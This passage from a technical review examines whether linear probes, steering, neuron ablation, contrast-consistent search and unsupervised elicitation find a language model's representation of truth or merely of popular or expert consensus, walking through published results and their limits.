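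*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction using true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, together with their negations, and modelled the effect of negation separately. When it negated claims that various models had been trained to accept or reject, the probe's scores moved as expected for all 12 models it could test. This is evidence that the probe doesn't only detect the word "not". But a probe that tracks what most people believe would also pass this test, because people who accept a claim usually reject its negation.

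Both believers and critics repeat a popular myth, so its exact words may be unusually common in the training text. Researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence and choose statements so that the average is similar across the four cells (true or false, widely believed or not). They should also test several paraphrases, since the model may recognise a myth only in its usual wording.

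If most false accepted claims are about health and most true accepted ones are about geography, a probe could score well by detecting the subject. Each subject should therefore supply statements for all four combinations of true or false and accepted or rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues matched topics in this way when they compared false claims that a character would have believed with false claims the character would have rejected. Testing the probe on subjects absent from its training data also helps.

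TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen its questions together with the answers. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that leaked test data raised scores but seldom changed which models ranked higher. Inflated scores are a bigger problem here than when comparing models, because the result depends on how high a probe scores on the disagreement set. Researchers therefore need to write new statements and keep them private. They can then compare the results with those on older statements about similar subjects.

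After building a test, researchers can run a check like that of Namjoo and colleagues on both the truth labels and the consensus labels. If a classifier can predict either label from length, hedging and negation alone, the groups of statements still differ in style. In HaluEval QA, another benchmark, the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly by form.

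### Someone has to know the answer

Someone has to know whether a statement is true to label it, and balancing the cells does not remove this more basic limitation. Every popular misconception in a test is a mistake that some people have already corrected. If they published the correction before the model's training cutoff, the training data probably includes it. A feature that tracks the best-informed source on each subject would pass every test built from such mistakes.

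If everyone believes a false claim, the researchers will put it among the true statements that people accept. A probe that correctly gives the claim a low score will then be marked wrong, like the direct translator in the vault example.

Some tests can avoid part of this problem. Researchers could train a model only on text written before mistakes were corrected, use calculations to settle claims that nobody has considered, or use tasks on which models already do better than people. They could also record a probe's scores now for claims that ongoing studies will settle, such as whether a common treatment works, and survey experts at the same time. A treatment's effect, unlike a future event, may already show in published data. If the experts were right on 450 of 500 such claims, truth and expert opinion would differ on the other 50, and nobody could have known which 50 when the probe scored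 them. But this method would find only the mistakes that the studies correct, and experts might have predicted some of those corrections if they had looked at all the data.

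## Training a probe with labels and checking that the model uses what it finds

After labelling statements, researchers choose where in the model to read activations, which statements to train on and how to fit the probe's weights to the labels. Each choice affects what the probe detects. Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model never uses, so researchers also alter the activations and check whether the model's answers change.

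### Where to read the activations

Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which token's activations to probe. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from this second run into the first, one layer and token at a time. Copying had the largest effect at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The activation at the city's name probably represents the city, and the one at the end of the prompt already encodes the answer. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes at the end of the statement, before the model turns the claim into an answer. They used the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, with all statements ending in "China" grouped together.

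Researchers often pick the layer where the average activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that this ratio peaked at different layers across nine tasks. In its main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes separated true from false simple statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. They would score "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Australia", probably because they detected the association between Paris and France. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

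The study also compared two directions. The general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, while the other reverses when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the general direction explained about 10% of the variation related to truth and the reversing one about 38%. They were equal at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bao and colleagues found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general direction become more alike as models become more capable.

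Adding text to the prompt can also change the direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one in many layers. The question without "Answer:" had little effect. A probe that reads the activation after "Answer:" may partly detect the word the model is about to output. The same may be true of Du and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training.

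### Which statements to train on

Marks and Tegmark wrote statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then added negations, opposites such as "smaller than", and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They also tested their probes on three collections of more varied statements from earlier work, including CommonClaim.

They took care to remove accidental clues to whether a statement was true. For instance, they drew the countries in false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. In the "and" statements, each half was true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, independently of the other, so the whole statement was true half the time.

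Training a probe on statements together with their opposites improved its average accuracy on other datasets. "Paris" and "France" are associated, but "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe trained on both forms can't rely on the association. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements in training also helped on statements about quite different subjects.

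Researchers could treat consensus the same way by training on equal numbers of statements from all four combinations of true or false and accepted or rejected by a given public. Opinion would then not help the probe predict the labels. If the probe still succeeded on new subjects, the activations would contain information about truth beyond that public's opinion. But this wouldn't show what a probe trained on ordinary facts detects. To find that out, researchers have to keep statements on which truth and opinion disagree out of the training set and use them for testing.

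### Two ways to find the weights

Logistic regression chooses the weights θ that minimise the average of

−y log σ(θ·x) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·x))

over the training statements, where θ·x is the probe's weighted sum and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The difference of means uses only the average activation μ of each group:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

When the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark multiply this difference by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. Σ measures how the numbers vary together within each group.

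The methods differ when activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Being true adds 1 to the first number and being false subtracts 1, while the sentence's formality adds an amount f to both numbers. If f averages zero among the true statements and among the false ones, the difference of means is (2, 0). A true statement with f = −2 has the activation (−1, −2), so a probe that uses the difference of means as its weights gives it a total of −2 and calls it false. The weights (1, −1) avoid this mistake because subtracting the second number from the first cancels f. Logistic regression and the covariance correction would both find weights close to these.

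But making a statement true moves its activation along the difference of means, not along (1, −1). A false statement with f = 3 is at (2, 3), and making it true without changing anything else moves it to (4, 3). A step along (1, −1) moves it to (3, 2) instead, where a true statement with f = 2 would be, so the step also makes the statement less formal.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar split in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They tested a range of directions

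θ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false)

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ applies the covariance correction strongly, and a very large one leaves the plain difference of means. They used these directions both to read activations and to steer the models, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. For truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews, the best probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. In steering towards truthful answers, however, the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference of means, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. So if steering along a probe's weights does little, the model may still use the information that the probe found.

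### What the transfer tests rule out

In Marks and Tegmark's tests, probes generalized better to new subjects in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. In these larger models, probes based on the difference of means generalized about as well as those trained with logistic regression.

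To rule out text probability as an explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where a statement's truth and its log probability had a correlation of 0.95, but failed on some datasets where the correlation was negative.

None of these tests separates truth from consensus. "Paris is not in France" is fairly probable text, but hardly anyone would accept it, so a probe that detects consensus would also rank negated statements correctly. People also agree about number comparisons as soon as they read them. Some of the CommonClaim labels probably record popular mistakes, but Marks and Tegmark reported only the overall accuracy on that set, so we can't tell how a probe handled those mislabeled claims.

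### Where truth directions fail

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* made its tasks harder by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. The simplest statements were single facts about cities, their negations and pairs of facts. Others required counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany, or arithmetic with up to three operations. The table shows results from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

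| Probe trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with one operation | City facts, negations and pairs | 0.96 |
| Counting in lists of five cities | The same kind of list | 0.82 |
| Counting in lists of two cities | Lists of five | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic with two operations | Three operations | Below 0.65 |

The first result is evidence that the feature is fairly general, because sums and cities have little in common. But the direction found with two-city lists hardly worked on five-city lists, although a probe trained on five-city lists showed that the activations contained relevant information. A model can check a claim about two cities as two separate facts. With three cities it probably has to count, and scores fell once lists reached that length.

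These failures are evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, that the same way of decoding a belief should work across subjects, isn't met. However, the study didn't measure whether the models could answer the harder questions themselves. The largest model it tested has 9 billion weights, and larger models may do better. Bao and colleagues had found weaker transfer to general question-answering benchmarks than to logical variations of simple statements, and the study suggests that the number of steps may explain this difference.

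The failures also make it harder to use calculations to separate truth from consensus. A low score for the claim about a debt growing at 7% a year may mean that the probe tracks people's intuition, or only that its direction doesn't work for calculations of this kind. Researchers should first test the probe on equally hard calculations where intuition and the right answer agree. If it fails on those, its score for the debt claim can't be used as evidence about consensus.

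### Adding a truth direction to the activations

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use what the probes find. They added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the model then labelled the statements "TRUE". They scaled each direction so that adding it would make the probe score the average false statement the same as the average true one.

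They measured the effect using D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE":

effect = (D_false, shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the shift raises the second average to 0.4, the effect is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels the shifted false statements "true" with the same confidence as it does true statements.

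| Training text | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

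The models do use these directions, even when the training statements were about cities and the test statements about Spanish. But the last row makes it hard to infer what a direction represents from its effect. The difference of means between likely and unlikely text was about as effective as several truth directions, though it was a poor guide to truth. It was weaker when Marks and Tegmark tried to make true statements look false, with effects of 0.54 and 0.27, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for cities and negations. They could not explain why this direction worked so well. One possible reason is that true Spanish translations are also likely text.

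### Steering whole answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered models while they wrote answers to TruthfulQA questions. They worked with attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. Many heads contained almost no information about whether an answer was truthful, but a probe on the best one was right 83.3% of the time. They selected the 48 best heads in LLaMA-7B and, at every new token, added to each head's activation

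α × s × θ

where θ is the head's truthful direction, s is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. They settled on α = 15, a very large push compared with the head's normal variation.

The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B and two assistants built from it. The last two columns show the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, because a model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment".

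| Model | Truthful before | Truthful after | Truthful × informative before | Truthful × informative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

Pushing LLaMA-7B in a random direction had almost no effect, and the gains appeared across most types of question. But Vicuna became less informative. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share implies a fall from about 93% to 84%. For this reason, *IDEEA* (2026), which uses Inference-Time Intervention as a baseline, still reports the combined score as its main result.

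Steering can also make answers more truthful without making them correct. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions, the models declined to answer far more of the questions on which their wrong answers had varied. They rarely switched to a correct answer, even on questions they had sometimes answered correctly before.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models gave the true answer a higher probability than every false one. LLaMA-7B did so on 25.7% of questions before steering and 25.9% after, while Vicuna rose from 33.3% to 38.9%. Steering therefore changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked the answers. The same directions also improved LLaMA-7B by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other question sets, so the effect wasn't confined to TruthfulQA.

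TruthfulQA's false answers are often popular misconceptions, so these results are some evidence that the directions don't simply represent popular opinion. But Li and colleagues found the directions using other questions from the same benchmark, where true answers often deny something, so steering may have made the models more inclined to deny claims or to write like a careful fact-checker. The benchmark also can't distinguish truth from expert opinion.

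### Switching neurons off

Besides adding a signal through steering, researchers can remove one and see whether the model gets worse. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, did this with individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to the model's computation. They gave six models TruthfulQA questions with two options, labelled A and B. For each neuron, they estimated how much it raised the probability of the correct option and subtracted the same estimate for the incorrect one. They selected neurons with a consistently large difference on half of the data, checked them on the other half, and then set those neurons to zero.

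| Model | Neurons set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% | 49.4% |

Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero made almost no difference, so the selected neurons matter for this task. *Truth Neurons* concludes that suppressing them makes models produce untruthful answers, but four of the six models ended up within a percentage point of 50%, the score expected from guessing. Those four results look more like guessing than a tendency to choose false answers. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell well below chance.

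The neurons may also help models choose between lettered options, whatever the question. OLMo-2-7B lost just over a point on TruthfulQA and less than a point on trivia questions. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, it fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A general loss of truthfulness should have lowered the other two scores more. Either way, the experiment shows that the neurons help produce answers marked correct, which could depend on a representation of truth or of informed opinion.

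### Steering on statements that people get wrong

A more informative experiment would find a direction using plain facts, then steer the model along it while the model answers questions about claims on which truth and popular opinion differ. The table shows how steering along several kinds of direction should change how likely the model is to accept three claims, assuming the public believes the claim about brains and rejects the one about Mercury.

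| What the direction represents | People use only a tenth of their brains | A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year | Paris is the capital of France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Less willing | More willing | No less willing |
| Popular opinion | More willing | Less willing | No less willing |
| Disagreement with the public | Less willing | More willing | Less willing |
| Denial of any claim | Less willing | Less willing | Less willing |

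If the first row's pattern held over many claims, it would show that steering moves the model towards truth and not towards popular opinion. Steering along random directions that disturb unrelated text equally should not produce the pattern. Steering towards expert opinion would produce it too, so ruling out that explanation requires claims that experts get wrong. For example, researchers could steer a model trained only on text from before 1980. Steering towards truth should make the model more likely to attribute ulcers to bacteria, while steering towards the medical opinion of the time should make it less likely to.

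Marks and Tegmark's method needs a different test. Adding their direction at the end of a statement marks that statement as true, but a direction for "people accept this" could also make the model answer "TRUE". With the direction added, researchers could ask the model whether the statement is true and whether most people believe it. If the direction represents truth, adding it should mainly change the first answer, but if it represents consensus, both answers should change.

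Nobody appears to have published either result. Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it has no survey of what people believe and doesn't score surprising truths separately. Sturgeon and colleagues have suitable statements for the beliefs of historical characters. They found that models trained to play a character defended that character's false beliefs about 27% of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation above average, and 7% when it was one below. This is only a correlation, because their main experiments didn't add the truth direction to the activations. Steering a model along the truth direction, and then along their separate direction for what a character would have believed, would show whether the two directions affect what it says differently.

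## Finding a truth-like feature without labels

All the truth directions so far came from statements that people had labelled, so they could reflect the labellers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS looks for a direction on which a statement's negation scores low whenever the statement scores high, as it should if the direction tracks truth. Public opinion mostly fits this pattern too, so the method does not by itself favour truth over consensus.

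### How contrast-consistent search works

To use CCS, researchers first turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair, which is two copies of the question, one completed with "Yes" and the other with "No". They then save the model's activation at the last token of each copy.

The two activations in a pair differ because the last words differ and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose each activation has two numbers. The last word adds 5 to the first number or subtracts 5 from it, and whether the text is true adds 1 to the second number or subtracts 1 from it.

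| Text | Activation | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Here the subtraction leaves only truth because "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions. If it were always right, the average "Yes" activation would be (5, 1), and the subtraction would remove truth as well. Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that CCS can fail on unbalanced ones. CCS also assumes that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction is the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this may be false.

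A linear probe then turns each activation into a score between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the score for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ the score for the "No" copy. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only if at least one of the scores is close to 0.

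To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. But the loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", because a probe with all its answers reversed can have an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which again uses the labels.

They also suggest a way to tell which of a probe's scores mean "false" without using labels. If the probe gives two statements opposite verdicts, one of them must be false, so a statement that joins them with "and" must be false too. The score for the joined statement is then the one that means "false". This wouldn't detect a probe that tracks consensus, because people who reject one half of such a statement usually reject the whole.

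### What the loss rewards

The table shows the loss for five pairs of scores.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | The probe's verdict | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | No | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Rejects both | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Accepts both | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

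For the question "Do people use only a tenth of their brains?", a probe that tracks truth would score "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9. If the public believes the answer is yes, a probe that tracks public opinion would reverse those scores and have the same loss, 0.01. Any set of opinions that treats a statement and its negation as opposites would fit equally well, so more questions of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two probes.

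When a question is unsettled, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, the loss does penalize a probe that reads assertability. Wright's argument from negation suggests that such a probe might give both copies 0.1, for a loss of 0.65. On settled questions, the loss penalizes neither assertability nor consensus, because each gives one copy a high score and the other a low one.

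But the loss also penalizes justified uncertainty. Suppose 10 of 100 questions are unsettled, and three probes all give 0.9 to the true answer and 0.1 to the false one on the other 90. On the unsettled questions, the first probe gives both answers 0.1, the second gives both 0.5, and the third gives 0.9 to one at random and 0.1 to the other. Their average losses are 0.074, 0.034 and 0.01. The loss therefore favours a probe that gives confident scores on every question, including those that nobody can answer.

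Similarly, if the public splits 70 to 30 on a question, a probe that outputs these shares has a loss of 0.09, while one that outputs only the majority's answer can get close to zero. Majority answers can be inconsistent, since most people may accept each of two statements while most reject the two joined by "and". CCS would not detect this because it only checks consistency between a statement and its negation.

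### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six open models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying the topic of a text and answering questions about a passage. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models. The sixth, T0, had trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
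| Asking directly, with equal numbers of each answer | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate than the stronger form of direct prompting, and its accuracy varied about half as much between different wordings of the prompt. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, so the feature it detected was more general than praise for products. The models tested are now old, and GPT-J, the one most like today's assistants, reached only 61.7%.

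The tasks also do little to distinguish what is true from what people would say. Asking whether a review is positive is almost the same as asking whether most readers would call it positive.

Burns and colleagues hoped to show that CCS still works when a model's output is false. They put a list of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. With UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, the accuracy of direct prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the models were hardly affected, and lists of correct answers had similar effects. The absurd list may have lowered accuracy just because it was unusual text, so this is weak evidence that CCS can find what a model represents as true when its output is false.

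The consistency and confidence terms may not matter much either. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. This method doesn't use the CCS loss, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that this suggests the contrast pairs account for much of the accuracy. The two copies of a question share its subject and wording, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what is unrelated to the answer.

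### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google, proved that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. Their first theorem starts from any rule h that sorts questions into two groups, marked 0 and 1. The rule could be "most doctors in 1975 would say yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

(h + 1 − h − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

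The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe then gives exactly the same answers as the rule, and no probe can have a lower loss.

The second theorem covers probes with scores between 0 and 1. For any such probe and any rule, another probe has the same loss and gives the rule's answers. This other probe replaces both scores s with 1 − s on each question where the original probe and the rule disagree.

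For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases, but the original confidence term falls from 0.09 to 0.04 because it only rewards scores near 0. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The confidence term is then 0.04 and the total loss is 0.05 in both cases.

These theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute every such rule from a model's activations, or that training would find it. Probably no direction in the activations records whether a question has an even number of letters. But representing what doctors think helps a model predict text, so a linear probe may well be able to detect medical opinion. CCS would then find truth or opinion depending on which is easier to find in the activations, since the loss is the same for both.

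### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the text. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each experiment. They also tried the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences between activations into two clusters.

The first experiment added "Banana" to both copies of half the film reviews and "Shed" to both copies of the rest. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to about 50%, which is chance. The principal component and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy.

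According to a reply in the comments on a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe can get a low CCS loss from a word that appears in both copies by detecting a combination of words. It gives high scores to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations. Each pair then has one high score and one low score, and the added word alone determines which copy gets the high one. A probe that gave every text ending in "Banana" a high score would accept both copies and incur a large penalty.

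The effect was weaker in some settings. A version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions was more resistant to the added words. On a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's CCS probes sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews, added that everyone agrees with her, and included a randomly chosen statement that she thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and were poor at predicting whether the review was actually positive or negative. The instruction-trained T5 model showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

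The probes may not have found consensus, even though everyone in the prompt agrees with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues warn that they don't know whether the probes track Alice's beliefs. The probes could simply detect whether the label at the end of the text matches the word in her stated opinion. One could check this by having Alice give her opinion without using either label, for example by saying that the reviewer loved the film.

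In the third experiment, Alice had to choose the topic of short texts, and the model had to work out her answer. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, and it gave two examples. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though the probes did relatively well on the other topics. The other two methods usually gave the right topic, as did CCS on the instruction-trained T5 model.

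The wording of this prompt makes the result hard to interpret. Each test text ended with a statement of which choice "Alice says". If Alice always gets companies wrong, then it is true that she says the wrong answer, so a probe that predicts her answer may be correctly detecting whether that statement is true. Ending the text with "The topic is" would remove this ambiguity.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, the probes on Chinchilla did poorly with a plain prompt. They improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths, whether or not it attributed those answers to a "Professor Smith". The other models showed less systematic differences.

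Such instructions could matter even if the methods detect knowledge, although Farquhar and colleagues argue otherwise. CCS needs the model to be actively evaluating whether the text is true, as Burns and colleagues had already acknowledged. The instructions may have made Chinchilla do this. They may also have made a careful expert's view more prominent than the popular one. Accuracy on TruthfulQA can't distinguish these explanations.

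Throughout these experiments, logistic regression with labels worked well, so the activations contained the right answers. The label-free methods often found a different feature because it was more prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues came closer to testing for a group's opinion in another experiment. They wrote claims that implied a political position associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS would find those beliefs. It did not clearly do so, and the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. A bug, a weak model or poor generalisation could explain this, and most of the team remained at least 90% confident that CCS can find other people's beliefs. Still, their evidence that CCS finds opinions comes only from the Alice results. They are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly useful for making AI systems safe, and about 70% confident of the same for similar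 methods.

### Twenty probes at right angles

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He ran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, ran it again with the new direction at right angles to the first, and continued until he had 20 directions. Average accuracy fell only slightly. With UnifiedQA, for example, it fell from 92% for the first direction to 91% for the second.

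Probes at right angles to each other can detect the same change, so this result doesn't mean that the model stores the answers 20 times. For example, if truth moves an activation along (1, 1), the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect the change. When Roger removed the difference of means from the activations, accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels.

Burns replied that he would treat the 20 probes as equivalent if they sort statements in roughly the same way. A disagreement set would be a good test of whether they do. The result would be relevant to the wider dispute over how many truth-like features a model contains.

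Roger also found that probes with random weights reached 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the researcher may reverse a probe's answers after seeing the labels, which turns a score of 30% into 70%. A fair baseline for CCS is therefore higher than 50%. Burns still considered the improvement large, since going from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors.

More surprisingly, CCS probes were often inconsistent on new questions. A probe that gives every text a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and some trained probes did worse than that on the test questions. They often gave both copies of a question high scores or both low scores, but their answers were still mostly right because the correct copy tended to score higher. So even the penalty on assertability may have little effect outside the training questions. Burns thought this mattered less for a method without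 labels, because researchers can train it on the questions they want to answer.

### More recent versions

CCS can produce different probes from different random starting weights. Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed the need for random starting weights by rewriting the search as an eigenproblem, a standard type of matrix problem that can be solved exactly. Their version is more reliable and performs about as well as the original, but an opinion that treats a statement and its negation as opposites can still satisfy the consistency requirement.

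Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested CCS on 16 models with up to 9 billion weights. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". CCS separated them with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion weights, but in only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models.

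They also measured how far each probe contradicted itself, using an index that is roughly the chance of accepting both statements in a pair or rejecting both. If a probe gives the safe statement 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index is

0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20

Some of the pairs differed only by the word "not", and others were separate sentences. In the larger models, the index differed by only 0.07 on average between these two types. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.32. This is good evidence that the probes respond to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word.

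Separating the pairs is not evidence that the probes detect truth. Harmful statements are often false, but many people also disapprove of them, so a probe that detects what is acceptable to say could separate the pairs equally well. Such a probe would also respond to "not", because adding "not" can turn an unacceptable statement into an acceptable one.

### Letting the model choose the labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach that doesn't use a probe. Their method searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent, then trains the model on those labels. It gives each possible set of labels the score

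U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled "True", and α sets how much predictability counts. Without the I term, labelling everything "True" could get a high score.

The search begins with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and usually rejects those that lower it, becoming stricter as it continues.

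Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, both on TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems. The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the search again, and one member of the team reproduced the findings with separate code.

The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that the method doesn't simply follow popular belief. But true answers in that benchmark are often denials, and labeling denials as true also makes labels easy to predict from one another. Labels that followed popular myths could be predictable and free of contradictions too.

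A task on which models do better than people gives more direct evidence. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. The method scored 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, while five human annotators scored about 60% on a sample of 100 pairs. If the model's labels had matched these people's judgements, they would also have been about 60% accurate. The margin of error on the human figure is about ten points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

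This shows that a method without labels can go beyond what individual people would say, but not that it would reject a widely shared mistake. The annotators were often wrong, but nothing indicates that they shared a firm false belief about the posts. The majority view of a larger group might also have been more accurate than one person's guess. The model had other evidence to draw on too, because much of its training text probably revealed the author's gender.

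Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then prompted the model to pick the better of two poems without mentioning this preference. The method did no better than chance. They explain that the preference was not salient to the model, meaning it was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem.

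The same limit could apply to truth. If what doctors accept is more salient to the pre-1980 model than what is true, the most coherent labeling of medical claims would probably mark "stress causes ulcers" as true.

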